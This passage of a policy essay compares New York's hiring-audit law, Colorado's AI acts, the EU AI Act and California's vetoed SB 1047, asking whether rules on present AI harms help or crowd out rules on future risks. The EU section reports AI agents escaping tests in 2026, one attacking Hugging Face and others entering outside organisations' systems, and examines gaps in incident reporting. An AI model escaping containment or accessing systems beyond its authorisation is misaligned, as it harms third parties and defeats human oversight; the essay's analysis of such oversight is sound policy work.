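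The employer must get an audit, although most employers lease the software from a vendor. The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor during the audit or have a financial interest in either.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. In an example from the city's rules, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, who have the highest rate:

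- Black applicants: 170 ÷ 390 = 43.6%
- White applicants: 412 ÷ 797 = 51.7%
- Impact ratio for Black applicants: 43.6 ÷ 51.7 = 0.84

Black applicants therefore move forward at 84% of the rate of white applicants. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

American employers usually compare such ratios with 0.8, because federal guidelines treat a lower figure as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 satisfies this law by publishing the figure, though other discrimination laws still apply.

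The auditor must also calculate ratios for combinations of sex and race, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's example, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8. The tool selects 7 of the 17 who applied, which gives a ratio of 0.79. They are about 0.7% of the applicants, so the auditor could omit the only ratio that would raise concern. The published summary would still have to give their number and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

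### Employers who decide that the law does not apply

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Suppose two companies lease the same hiring software. One bases 40% of its decision on the software's score and 30% each on an interview and a work sample, so it needs an audit. The other weights all three equally. It needs no audit as long as it doesn't let the score overrule the other two, and it doesn't have to tell anyone how it concluded that it was exempt. Applicants can't see the weights, so they can't tell which company needs an audit.

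For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audit reports and notices to candidates on the websites and job listings of 391 employers. The students searched in late 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with current openings in New York City, they found 14 audit reports and 12 notices.

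These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may use no such software, have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply. They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

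The audits that employers published look suspiciously good. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Declining can be rational, because Wright and colleagues calculate that an employer that ignores the law risks at most $547,500 a year in fines, while a bad ratio on its website could help someone win a larger discrimination case.

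The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the law had been in force for only a few months. But public audits remained rare. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a public audit.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law in its first two years. The auditors judged enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and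 Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. All 32 had published something, so the department was missing problems even among the employers that had tried hardest to comply.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it depended on complaints because its resources were limited. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better training and more use of the city's technical experts. But it would not study why so few people complain, set up a process to look for violations without a complaint, or commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors had found.

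The department has grown since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. Such a team could audit hiring software much better than the department did before. The expansion is hard to credit to Local Law 144, however, because it came under a new mayor and commissioner with much broader plans for consumer protection. Their largest settlement, $131.5 million from DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay.

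### Was anyone reassured?

Neither Wright and colleagues nor the Comptroller asked New Yorkers whether they knew about the law or trusted it. The indirect evidence suggests few job seekers had much reason to feel protected. The students often failed to find a notice or an audit after clicking through more than 15 pages, even though they had training and knew what to look for. The low number of complaints could mean that applicants trust the law, but could equally mean that they have never heard of it, can't tell when software has rejected them, or phoned the hotline without success.

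The department is the most likely to have been falsely reassured. It saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but under this law an inspector can conclude very little from a lack of evidence. Anyone who relied on the published ratios would probably also overestimate how fair hiring software is.

Even these examples concern false assurance about hiring bias, and the New York record contains no evidence that the law made anyone less worried about future risks. State legislators later passed the RAISE Act, which covers the most capable models, but they are separate from the city council and might have acted earlier or later without Local Law 144. The simplest reading is that the law was weak and most people didn't notice it.

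### Colorado's two AI acts

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 (SB 24-205) was more ambitious. It covered AI systems that played a substantial part in important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, health care and education. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists its main duties, which included taking reasonable care to avoid discrimination, assessing the impact of high-risk uses, and reporting known or foreseeable discrimination to the state's attorney general. Governor Jared Polis signed the act but asked legislators to revisit it before its February 2026 effective date, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

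The first attempt to amend the act failed in spring 2025. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and the act's original sponsor, introduced an amending bill and reportedly killed it a week later, on 5 May. The National Law Review quotes a letter from the same day saying that "many months" of talks had not been enough.

Polis then called a special session for August 2025, partly to deal with the act. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* describes five hectic days in which the sponsors announced a deal and business and technology groups attacked a clause on liability. The sponsors then dropped the rewrite and agreed to delay the act's start to 30 June 2026.

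Before that date, the AI developer xAI challenged the act in federal court, and on 24 April 2026 the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. LawFuel calls this the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. On 27 April, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement of the act.

Meanwhile, a task force appointed by Polis had negotiated a replacement in private (States Newsroom, 2026). Rodriguez and other leading Democrats introduced it as SB 26-189 in the last days of the 2026 session. The House passed it 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

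The replacement is mostly about disclosure. Businesses that use automated technology to "materially influence" an important decision must tell people beforehand and explain an unfavourable outcome within 30 days. People can then correct their data and ask for a human review. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy rights campaign group, objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the bill removed many of the original safety and testing requirements.

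The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state may not be able to enforce it then. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) explains that the attorney general held a hearing on draft rules on 26 October, and that xAI can ask for an injunction until 28 days after the final rules are issued. A federal court has suspended enforcement until it decides that request. So in November 2026, two and a half years after Polis signed the first act, no business had yet been required to comply with either version. The EU has also postponed its requirements for high-risk systems.

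### What the dispute used up

Colorado's formal work on revising the act took less than a month in total. The first amending bill lasted about a week, the attempt in the special session five days, and the replacement less than two weeks, and legislators had other business on many of those days. But the private negotiations took much longer, and they involved the Senate majority leader, whose time matters more than most because he helps decide what the Senate takes up.

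If the dispute crowded out any proposal on future risks, it was most plausibly a whistleblower bill from February 2025. The Colorado General Assembly's *HB25-1212* (2025) would have barred some AI developers from punishing workers who reported certain dangers to public safety. It would have applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train a single foundation model, a large model that can serve many purposes.

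Colorado Capitol Watch's *Public Safety Protections Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that on 5 May 2025 the House put off debate on this bill until 9 May. The session ended before then, so the bill died. Rodriguez's amending bill had already failed in a Senate committee on 5 May.

The record does not show that the dispute over the AI Act delayed the whistleblower bill or caused it to fail, though the timing suggests it might have. The entry gives no reason for postponing the debate. The two bills had different sponsors and were in different chambers, and the whistleblower bill may have lacked votes. Even without the dispute, legislators might have spent the time on other issues, such as water or schools.

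Colorado's legislature also passed more than one AI law in a single session. The Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other laws from the year of the rewrite, including one that covers both health insurers' use of AI and payment for AI psychotherapy. These laws also address present harms, so they don't show that a bill on frontier models would have had enough time or support to pass.

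The whistleblower bill also provides a little evidence for the stepping-stone claim, because it uses the 2024 act's definition of artificial intelligence. Tokson, Arbel and Lin expect existing statutes to be reused in this way, but the reuse saved the drafters only a few lines, and the bill failed anyway.

Colorado legislators replaced their act's central category, "high-risk" AI systems, before the act took effect, which gives little support to the worry that a law's first categories become fixed. But businesses wanted lighter duties at the time, and legislators might find it much harder to change a definition that suits the companies it covers.

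A long fight over hiring software could also discourage politicians from regulating AI at all. Rodriguez blamed "massive amounts of money" for the end of his 2024 law (*‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*, Kiowa County Press, 2026). He told CBS News (2026) that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time". If other legislators conclude that AI bills aren't worth the trouble, the 2024 act will have made rules on future risks less likely without reassuring anyone. So far this is only a possibility, and companies that fought the 2024 act might have fought a law on frontier models just as hard.

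### What a weak law can teach

Defenders of these laws can reply that weak enforcement is a reason to enforce them better. The Comptroller's recommendations take this approach, and they should help with misrouted calls and careless reviews. They can't do much about the definition of a covered tool, under which an employer who gives the software's score a third of the weight needs no audit.

Defenders can also say that it is better to learn how to write audits from a city hiring law than from a law meant to prevent a catastrophe. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, offer their experience with Local Law 144 to other cities and states drafting similar rules. They work for Eticas.ai, which makes software for these audits, so they have an interest in more places requiring them. Wright and colleagues suggest several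 specific repairs:

- cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer uses it
- put all audits in one public repository, in a standard format
- set a minimum impact ratio
- make employers report on bias in the human alternative too

The first two would be just as useful in a law on frontier models. A developer shouldn't be able to decide privately that the law doesn't cover its model, and outsiders should be able to find the test results. The impact ratio would not carry over, because it compares outcomes across thousands of past decisions, and nobody can measure the risk of a first catastrophe that way.

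Wright and colleagues also think the law has begun to build some capacity, despite its flaws. It has created work for auditors and made some employers ask what their software does. One company told them it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City.

Newer state laws avoid some of New York's mistakes. Illinois now prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, so employers can't comply just by publishing a bad audit result. Connecticut's 2026 act lets courts consider anti-bias testing in an employer's favour, which gives employers an incentive to test that is missing from New York's law. But in Connecticut and Colorado, whether a tool is covered still depends on how much it influences a decision. Participants at Colorado's October hearing were still asking what "materially influences" means, according to Sheppard.

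Connecticut's act also deals with both kinds of risk. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the act sets rules on employment decisions and protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Colorado's separate bill to protect such whistleblowers had failed a year earlier. Two states are too few to show that including the protection in a broader AI law helped it pass, but in Connecticut the rules on hiring software evidently did not prevent its passage.

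## The EU AI Act and the late addition of general-purpose models

Like Connecticut's act, the European Union's AI Act deals with both present harms and future risks, but legislators added most of the rules on future risks late. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a draft in April 2021 that was nearly all about particular uses of AI. The Act that entered into force in August 2024 also had a chapter on general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can perform many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. How legislators changed the draft between those dates is evidence on whether working on present uses keeps them from noticing other issues.

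### A draft that sorted AI by use

The 2021 draft divided AI systems into four groups:

- a few banned practices, such as social scoring by public authorities
- high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, credit scoring, marking exams or border control, and AI that keeps machines or medical devices safe
- systems that only had to be open about what they were, such as chatbots and deepfakes
- everything else, which got no new duties

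Most of the draft concerned the high-risk group. Before selling a system in this group, the provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) had to manage the risks, check the training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. A system's group depended mainly on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider described in instructions and marketing.

Classifying AI by its intended purpose works well for a program that sorts CVs but badly for GPT-3, which OpenAI had released nearly a year before the draft. GPT-3 could sort CVs, write code or compose a poem, depending on what the user typed, so it had no single intended purpose. The draft neither banned it nor listed it as high-risk, though a chatbot built on it would have had to tell people that it was a machine.

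If a software company had turned GPT-3 into a hiring tool, it would have become the provider of a high-risk system, responsible for training data it had never seen and a model it could not inspect. OpenAI, which had the data and could change the model, would have had no obligations under the high-risk rules.

### Duties for models, before and after ChatGPT

Legislators noticed this problem before ChatGPT existed. The first provisions on general-purpose AI appeared in late 2021 and became a focus of discussion in 2022, according to *AI Act and Open Source*, Open Future's account of the drafting.

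The Council, which represents the member states' governments, made the first attempt, proposing a new Article 52a on general-purpose systems. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, welcomed the article because "for the first time ever regulating general AI is on the table". But the article mostly made the existing gap explicit. Under it, selling a general-purpose system did not in itself bring the system under the Act, and whoever adapted one for a regulated use became its provider.

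France, which chaired the Council in early 2022, reversed this approach and proposed duties for the original developers. National officials discussed the French text on 17 May 2022, according to Agence Europe. The text defined general-purpose systems by tasks such as image and speech recognition, and included open-source software.

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so work on it had begun before the release. Article 4b of the position extended the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might have high-risk uses, once the Commission had specified how the requirements would apply. A developer could avoid these duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions.

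The European Parliament went further in June 2023. Its Article 28b gave developers of "foundation models" duties that applied regardless of how the models were used, including identifying and reducing foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights and democracy. In a note on the final negotiations, the Council of the EU described the aim of both articles as sharing responsibilities more fairly among the companies that build and use AI. That aim concerns who pays for compliance, and it would have made sense even without fears of a catastrophe.

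In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Under the compromise reached in December, all developers of these models must document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also test them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025.

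### Were the drafters blinded?

One reading of this history is that the drafters concentrated on present uses and so missed everything else. The legal scholar Kolt made the best-known criticism of this kind in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, written soon after ChatGPT's release. A "black swan" is an extreme event that people fail to predict but find easy to explain afterwards, such as the 2008 financial crisis. Kolt argued that proposals in Europe and the United States dealt mainly with immediate risks and neglected general-purpose systems, the spread of AI to people who would misuse it, and damage to social and political institutions.

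Kolt was right that the 2021 draft neglected catastrophic risks, but Kolt's explanation does little to support the diversion claim. In that explanation, people, including lawmakers, tend to overlook rare disasters in many fields, and conventional risk analysis encourages them to dismiss whatever is improbable or hard to measure. Developers also have little reason to prevent harms that fall on others. If this is correct, the drafters would probably have neglected catastrophic risks even if they had never thought about hiring software.

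The omission was also brief, since the Council proposed its first article on general-purpose systems about seven months after the draft. The content of the early amendments is stronger evidence for a diversion effect. Article 52a left compliance to whoever chose a use for the system, and Article 4b extended the high-risk category to models it didn't suit. The drafters had noticed general-purpose models but were trying to fit them into existing categories. They created a separate category only after ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to these models.

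On the opposite reading, having a bill already under negotiation let legislators act quickly. The Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. At the same pace, a separate bill on general-purpose models proposed the day ChatGPT came out would have entered into force in March 2026, about 19 months after the actual rules did in August 2024. This comparison favors the separate bill by assuming an immediate proposal, when the Commission usually spends a long time preparing one. But a short bill that affected only a few developers might have moved faster than a long one that affected most of the economy.

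I think the second reading fits the record better, but it supports only part of the stepping-stone claim. No regulator had enforced any of the rules on present uses when legislators added the rules on models, so experience of enforcement can't have helped. It helped that the text was unfinished and that the negotiators already knew the subject. This was partly luck, because if OpenAI had released ChatGPT two years later, the Act would already have been law, and the EU would have had to rely on whatever powers the Act gave it to make updates.

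### Powers to update the Act

Kolt wanted AI law to anticipate large-scale harm, to try several regulatory strategies at once and to keep testing new ones. The final Act contains several provisions for keeping up with changes in AI. The table describes the versions legislators adopted in 2024.

| Device | Who can act | How quickly | Use by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP | The developer, who must notify the Commission | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it | In use since August 2025 |
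| Changing that threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Three to six months after the Commission adopts the change | No known change |
| Designating a model as a systemic risk | The Commission, on its own or after a warning from its Scientific Panel | No fixed period | No known designation |
| Adding uses to the high-risk list | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Three to six months after the Commission adopts the change | No known addition |
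| Periodic review | The Commission reports, and Parliament and the Council decide whether to legislate | Every year for the lists of banned and high-risk uses, every four years for the whole Act | First full evaluation due in 2029 |
| Code of Practice | The Commission's AI Office, with outside experts | About nine months for the first version | In use since its publication in July 2025 |

FLOP are the individual calculations a computer performs, and 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. GPT-3, the model that exposed the draft's weakness, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. That is a thirtieth of the threshold, so the strictest duties would not have applied to it. Those duties are meant for larger future models. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the developer bears the burden of proof.

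The presumption applies before a model is released, and it doesn't require an official to foresee a particular danger. The European Commission says companies must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. People disagree about how well computing power predicts danger, and the Commission's authority to designate models is meant to cover dangerous ones below the computing threshold.

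That power depends partly on the Scientific Panel, which can warn the Commission about a model if a simple majority of its members agree, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members only in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Nobody could therefore send such a warning during the first ten months in which the duties applied.

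The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list only within the eight areas already on it, such as employment and education. It could add a new kind of hiring software, but adding a new area, such as biological research, would require ordinary legislation, as would a new ban.

Ordinary legislation was quick when governments wanted it to be. The Commission proposed a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Negotiators wanted to finish before the high-risk rules took effect in August, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that spring. The process took eight months, not much longer than the slowest use of the Commission's special powers.

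The Code of Practice is more flexible than the Act because neither Parliament nor the Council has to vote on it. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives few details, and the Code describes how they can do so. Farrell and Emborg, in *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, call it a set of guidelines for compliance. Signing is voluntary. Most leading developers have signed, but a company that doesn't must still show that it complies with the Act in some other way. The AI Office can arrange a revision when models change, though it missed the Act's deadline for the first version by more than two months.

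*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025) surveyed 29 European experts on AI policy in mid-2024. They broadly agreed that whether regulation stays useful as AI changes will depend more on enforcement than on the law's scope or technical details. The sample was small and included hardly anyone from industry, and the experts were predicting the effects of an Act that had barely begun. The record so far is consistent with their view, because the presumption and the Code are in daily use, while the powers to rewrite thresholds and lists have apparently had no effect.

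Easy updating also has drawbacks. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the Act as a space for constant experiment and regulatory learning, and argues that this makes it less stable. Companies may delay compliance if they expect the rules to change, and a government that can tighten a law quickly can usually loosen it quickly too.

### The rules that the EU postponed

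The Omnibus mostly loosened the Act. It delayed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It did not change the timetable for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission's powers over their developers began on 2 August 2026, as planned.

The EU postponed the rules on present uses, which were the core of the 2021 draft. The Commission can now fine a developer for failing to deal with the risk that a model escapes human control, but an employer that screens applicants with high-risk software won't have to meet the Act's main requirements until the end of 2027, although existing discrimination law still applies. If regulating present uses had exhausted the EU's political effort, one would expect the rules on future risks to take effect later than the rules on present uses.

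The EU did not postpone every rule on present harms, so it would be wrong to conclude that future risks displaced those harms. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that, from the same day in August, chatbots must identify themselves as machines and deepfakes must carry a label. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. In January the Commission had opened an investigation into the social network X after such images, made with X's AI tool Grok, appeared there.

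A more likely explanation for the timetable is who has to comply. The high-risk rules affect many businesses, including European manufacturers, hospitals and banks, and the technical standards for compliance were late. The rules on the most advanced models affect a handful of developers, most of them American. A ban on sexual deepfakes faces almost no reputable opposition. On this account, the timetable reflects the number and influence of the companies affected more than how legislators rank present and future dangers.

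The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other systems, which also limits crowding out. But the AI Office also supervises AI systems whose developer made the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms. It has drafted a template for assessing how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Figures on how the office divides its staff would show whether such work takes much time away from frontier models.

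### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Another legal commentary, Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, gives the date as 29 August, but the earlier date must be closer because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

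According to Mondaq, the AI Office sent two sets of letters. In one, it asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor their models after release. The other set, mostly about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Copyright is a present concern, so the AI Office was dealing with both present and future risks from its first month of enforcement. The number of letters doesn't show how it divided its effort, because a letter about a missing summary takes much less work than an inquiry into a company's security.

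The August requests were probably binding in practice, although each letter was headed "Simple request for information". Mondaq calls such requests legally binding. Under the Act's rules on AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. But the August letters went to developers of general-purpose models, and the Act as adopted in 2024 lets the Commission fine those developers for failing to comply with a request.

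The Commission then turned to particular incidents. In July agents running on OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in *The Indian Express*. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. He and Cave had argued in 2019 that splitting near-term from long-term concerns was a mistake.

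In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the Euronews report, says the Commission had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. On 6 November the Commission sent further questions. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* later cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

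This is fast for a regulator, and it is the best evidence in the European case that an existing law helps with a new danger. On the day its powers began, the Commission had a legal basis for its questions, a team to read the answers and a panel of experts to consult. But little of this came from the rules on present uses, because the EU set up the AI Office and the panel mainly to supervise general-purpose models. Under the 2021 draft, national authorities would have done most of the enforcement, and they might have found it much harder to question OpenAI.

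The same events also show how little the Commission knew. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that companies had reported incidents but that Brussels lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

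In August she had said "Europe anticipated this development", as quoted in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. That is a fair description of the final Act but not of the Commission's draft, and a listener could easily think it means the danger is under control. Campaigners at least were not reassured. Uuk, who writes a newsletter for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks, describes an open letter calling for evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market. Its signatories also want the EU to check companies' claims about computing power and test results rather than rely on them. They treated the Act as a reason to ask for more, as the stepping-stone claim predicts, but they are a small and unusually well-informed group.

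### Accidents during testing

Two parts of the Act fit the summer's incidents badly. The first is the definition of a serious incident, which developers of the most advanced models must report. The Act means a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
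- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

All four require actual damage. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and reaches another company's network but fails to get past the firewall. Nobody is hurt and no data leaks, so the escape is probably not a serious incident, although a regulator trying to prevent a catastrophe would want to know about it. The Code of Practice goes further and asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including a model copying itself out of the developer's systems, but companies that haven't signed have made no commitment to do this.

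Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (*Lawfare*) that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The duty to report can therefore depend on how much damage an escaped agent happens to do, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the escape was.

The second problem is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Tests in real-world conditions are not exempt, but the Act defines such a test as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose. Nobody intended the agents to attack Hugging Face, so their activity on the internet does not seem to count as such a test. The concept of intended purpose also failed to accommodate general-purpose models in 2021.

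Many lawyers therefore doubt that the Act applies. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official disagreed. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

This reading would cover the attack, but developers' duties to assess risks and secure their models, which are meant to prevent escapes, would begin only when a model got out. A developer could leave a test environment badly secured and break no rule until then. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that an incident could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then have to explain why the research exemption doesn't cover that assessment.

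The exemption matters most for models that a company never sells. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) points out that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack, according to OpenAI's technical report. Andrš argues that companies can't assume such models are outside the Act. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, supports this by excluding a model used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are not affected. A company that uses an unreleased model to write the code of its next product may not meet these conditions, though a model that only takes part in a cybersecurity evaluation probably would.

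If the lawyers are right, this is a gap in coverage, because legislators meant the rules on advanced models to address loss of control and cyberattacks. The gap's origin partly supports the worry about fixed categories. The 2021 draft followed product safety law, which takes effect when a company puts something on the market, and the chapter on general-purpose models kept that starting point. But negotiators also deliberately exempted research, to protect laboratories from paperwork. They may have expected a model in testing to stay there, as most people did at the time.

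The Commission can't close the gap with its powers to update the Act, which cover thresholds, lists and technical annexes but not the research exemption or the definition of a serious incident. It must either persuade the courts to accept its broad reading or ask Parliament and the Council to amend the Act. The Omnibus took effect two weeks after the attack, too soon to be a response to it. That amendment passed in eight months, but many businesses supported it, and some of them would oppose extending the Act to research.

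## California's vetoed bill SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was almost entirely about future risks, whereas the EU added its rules on those risks to a bill about other things. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, saying it could give the public a "false sense of security".

Newsom worried that a law on some future risks would make the public complacent about others, whereas people who make the diversion claim usually worry that a law on present harms will make the public complacent about future risks. His argument therefore can't be used to show that regulating today's AI is a distraction. But both arguments depend on laws creating false assurance, and enough has happened since 2024 to check part of Newsom's.

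### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have placed its main duties on anyone who trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and whose computing for that training cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It would have placed the same duties on a company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on additional data) if the company used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million.

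Compute thresholds were new to the law at the time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) traces the first one in force to President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked.

Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which meant:

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
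- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

SB 1047 would have required the developer, before training began, to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to follow the protocol and publish it, apart from trade secrets and other sensitive details. Before using the model for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm. The developer could not use or release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year.

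The first of these duties would have applied earlier than the EU's, since the EU Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The bill also defined safety incidents more broadly. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the state's attorney general about any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as a model escaping or a critical failure of its controls. An incident didn't have to hurt anyone to qualify, so the bill might have covered the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

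The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation harmed people or property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. KQED's *California Blinks* reports that Wiener had removed language allowing lawsuits over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, told KQED that the weakened bill's value was mostly symbolic.

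The bill was about models that did not yet exist. While it was pending, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, noted in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation* that it would not apply to any publicly available model. Wiener saw the harms as less distant, telling KQED that people were already trying to cause them and that the question was whether AI would make it easier. His point about people's intentions is fair, but the bill depended on a prediction about what the next models would let them do.

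### Newsom's argument

The veto message, from the Office of the Governor of California, accepts more of Wiener's case than one might expect. Newsom agreed that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that the state might have to act without Congress. His main objection can be set out in five steps:

1. SB 1047 covers only the largest and most expensive models.
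2. Smaller, specialised models may become as dangerous as those models, or more so.
3. If the bill becomes law, the public will believe that the state has AI under control.
4. Because of the second step, that belief will be false.
5. A law that creates such a belief is worse than no law for now.

The second step is an empirical claim about AI models, which later models can help test. The third is a claim about public psychology, and Newsom offered no survey, experiment or past case to support it. He did not state the fifth step, but his argument for the veto depends on it.

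The fifth step doesn't follow from the others. Suppose a state inspects only large dams, and some people who live below a small dam wrongly assume it has been inspected too. The inspections still prevent floods. Inspecting no dams would be better only if this false confidence did more damage than the inspections prevented, for instance by stopping a campaign that would have got every dam inspected.

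Newsom also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even when it did something trivial, without considering whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. This argument supports regulating how AI is used, as the EU's 2021 draft did before lawmakers had to work out how to cover GPT-3.

### Would he have signed a broader bill?

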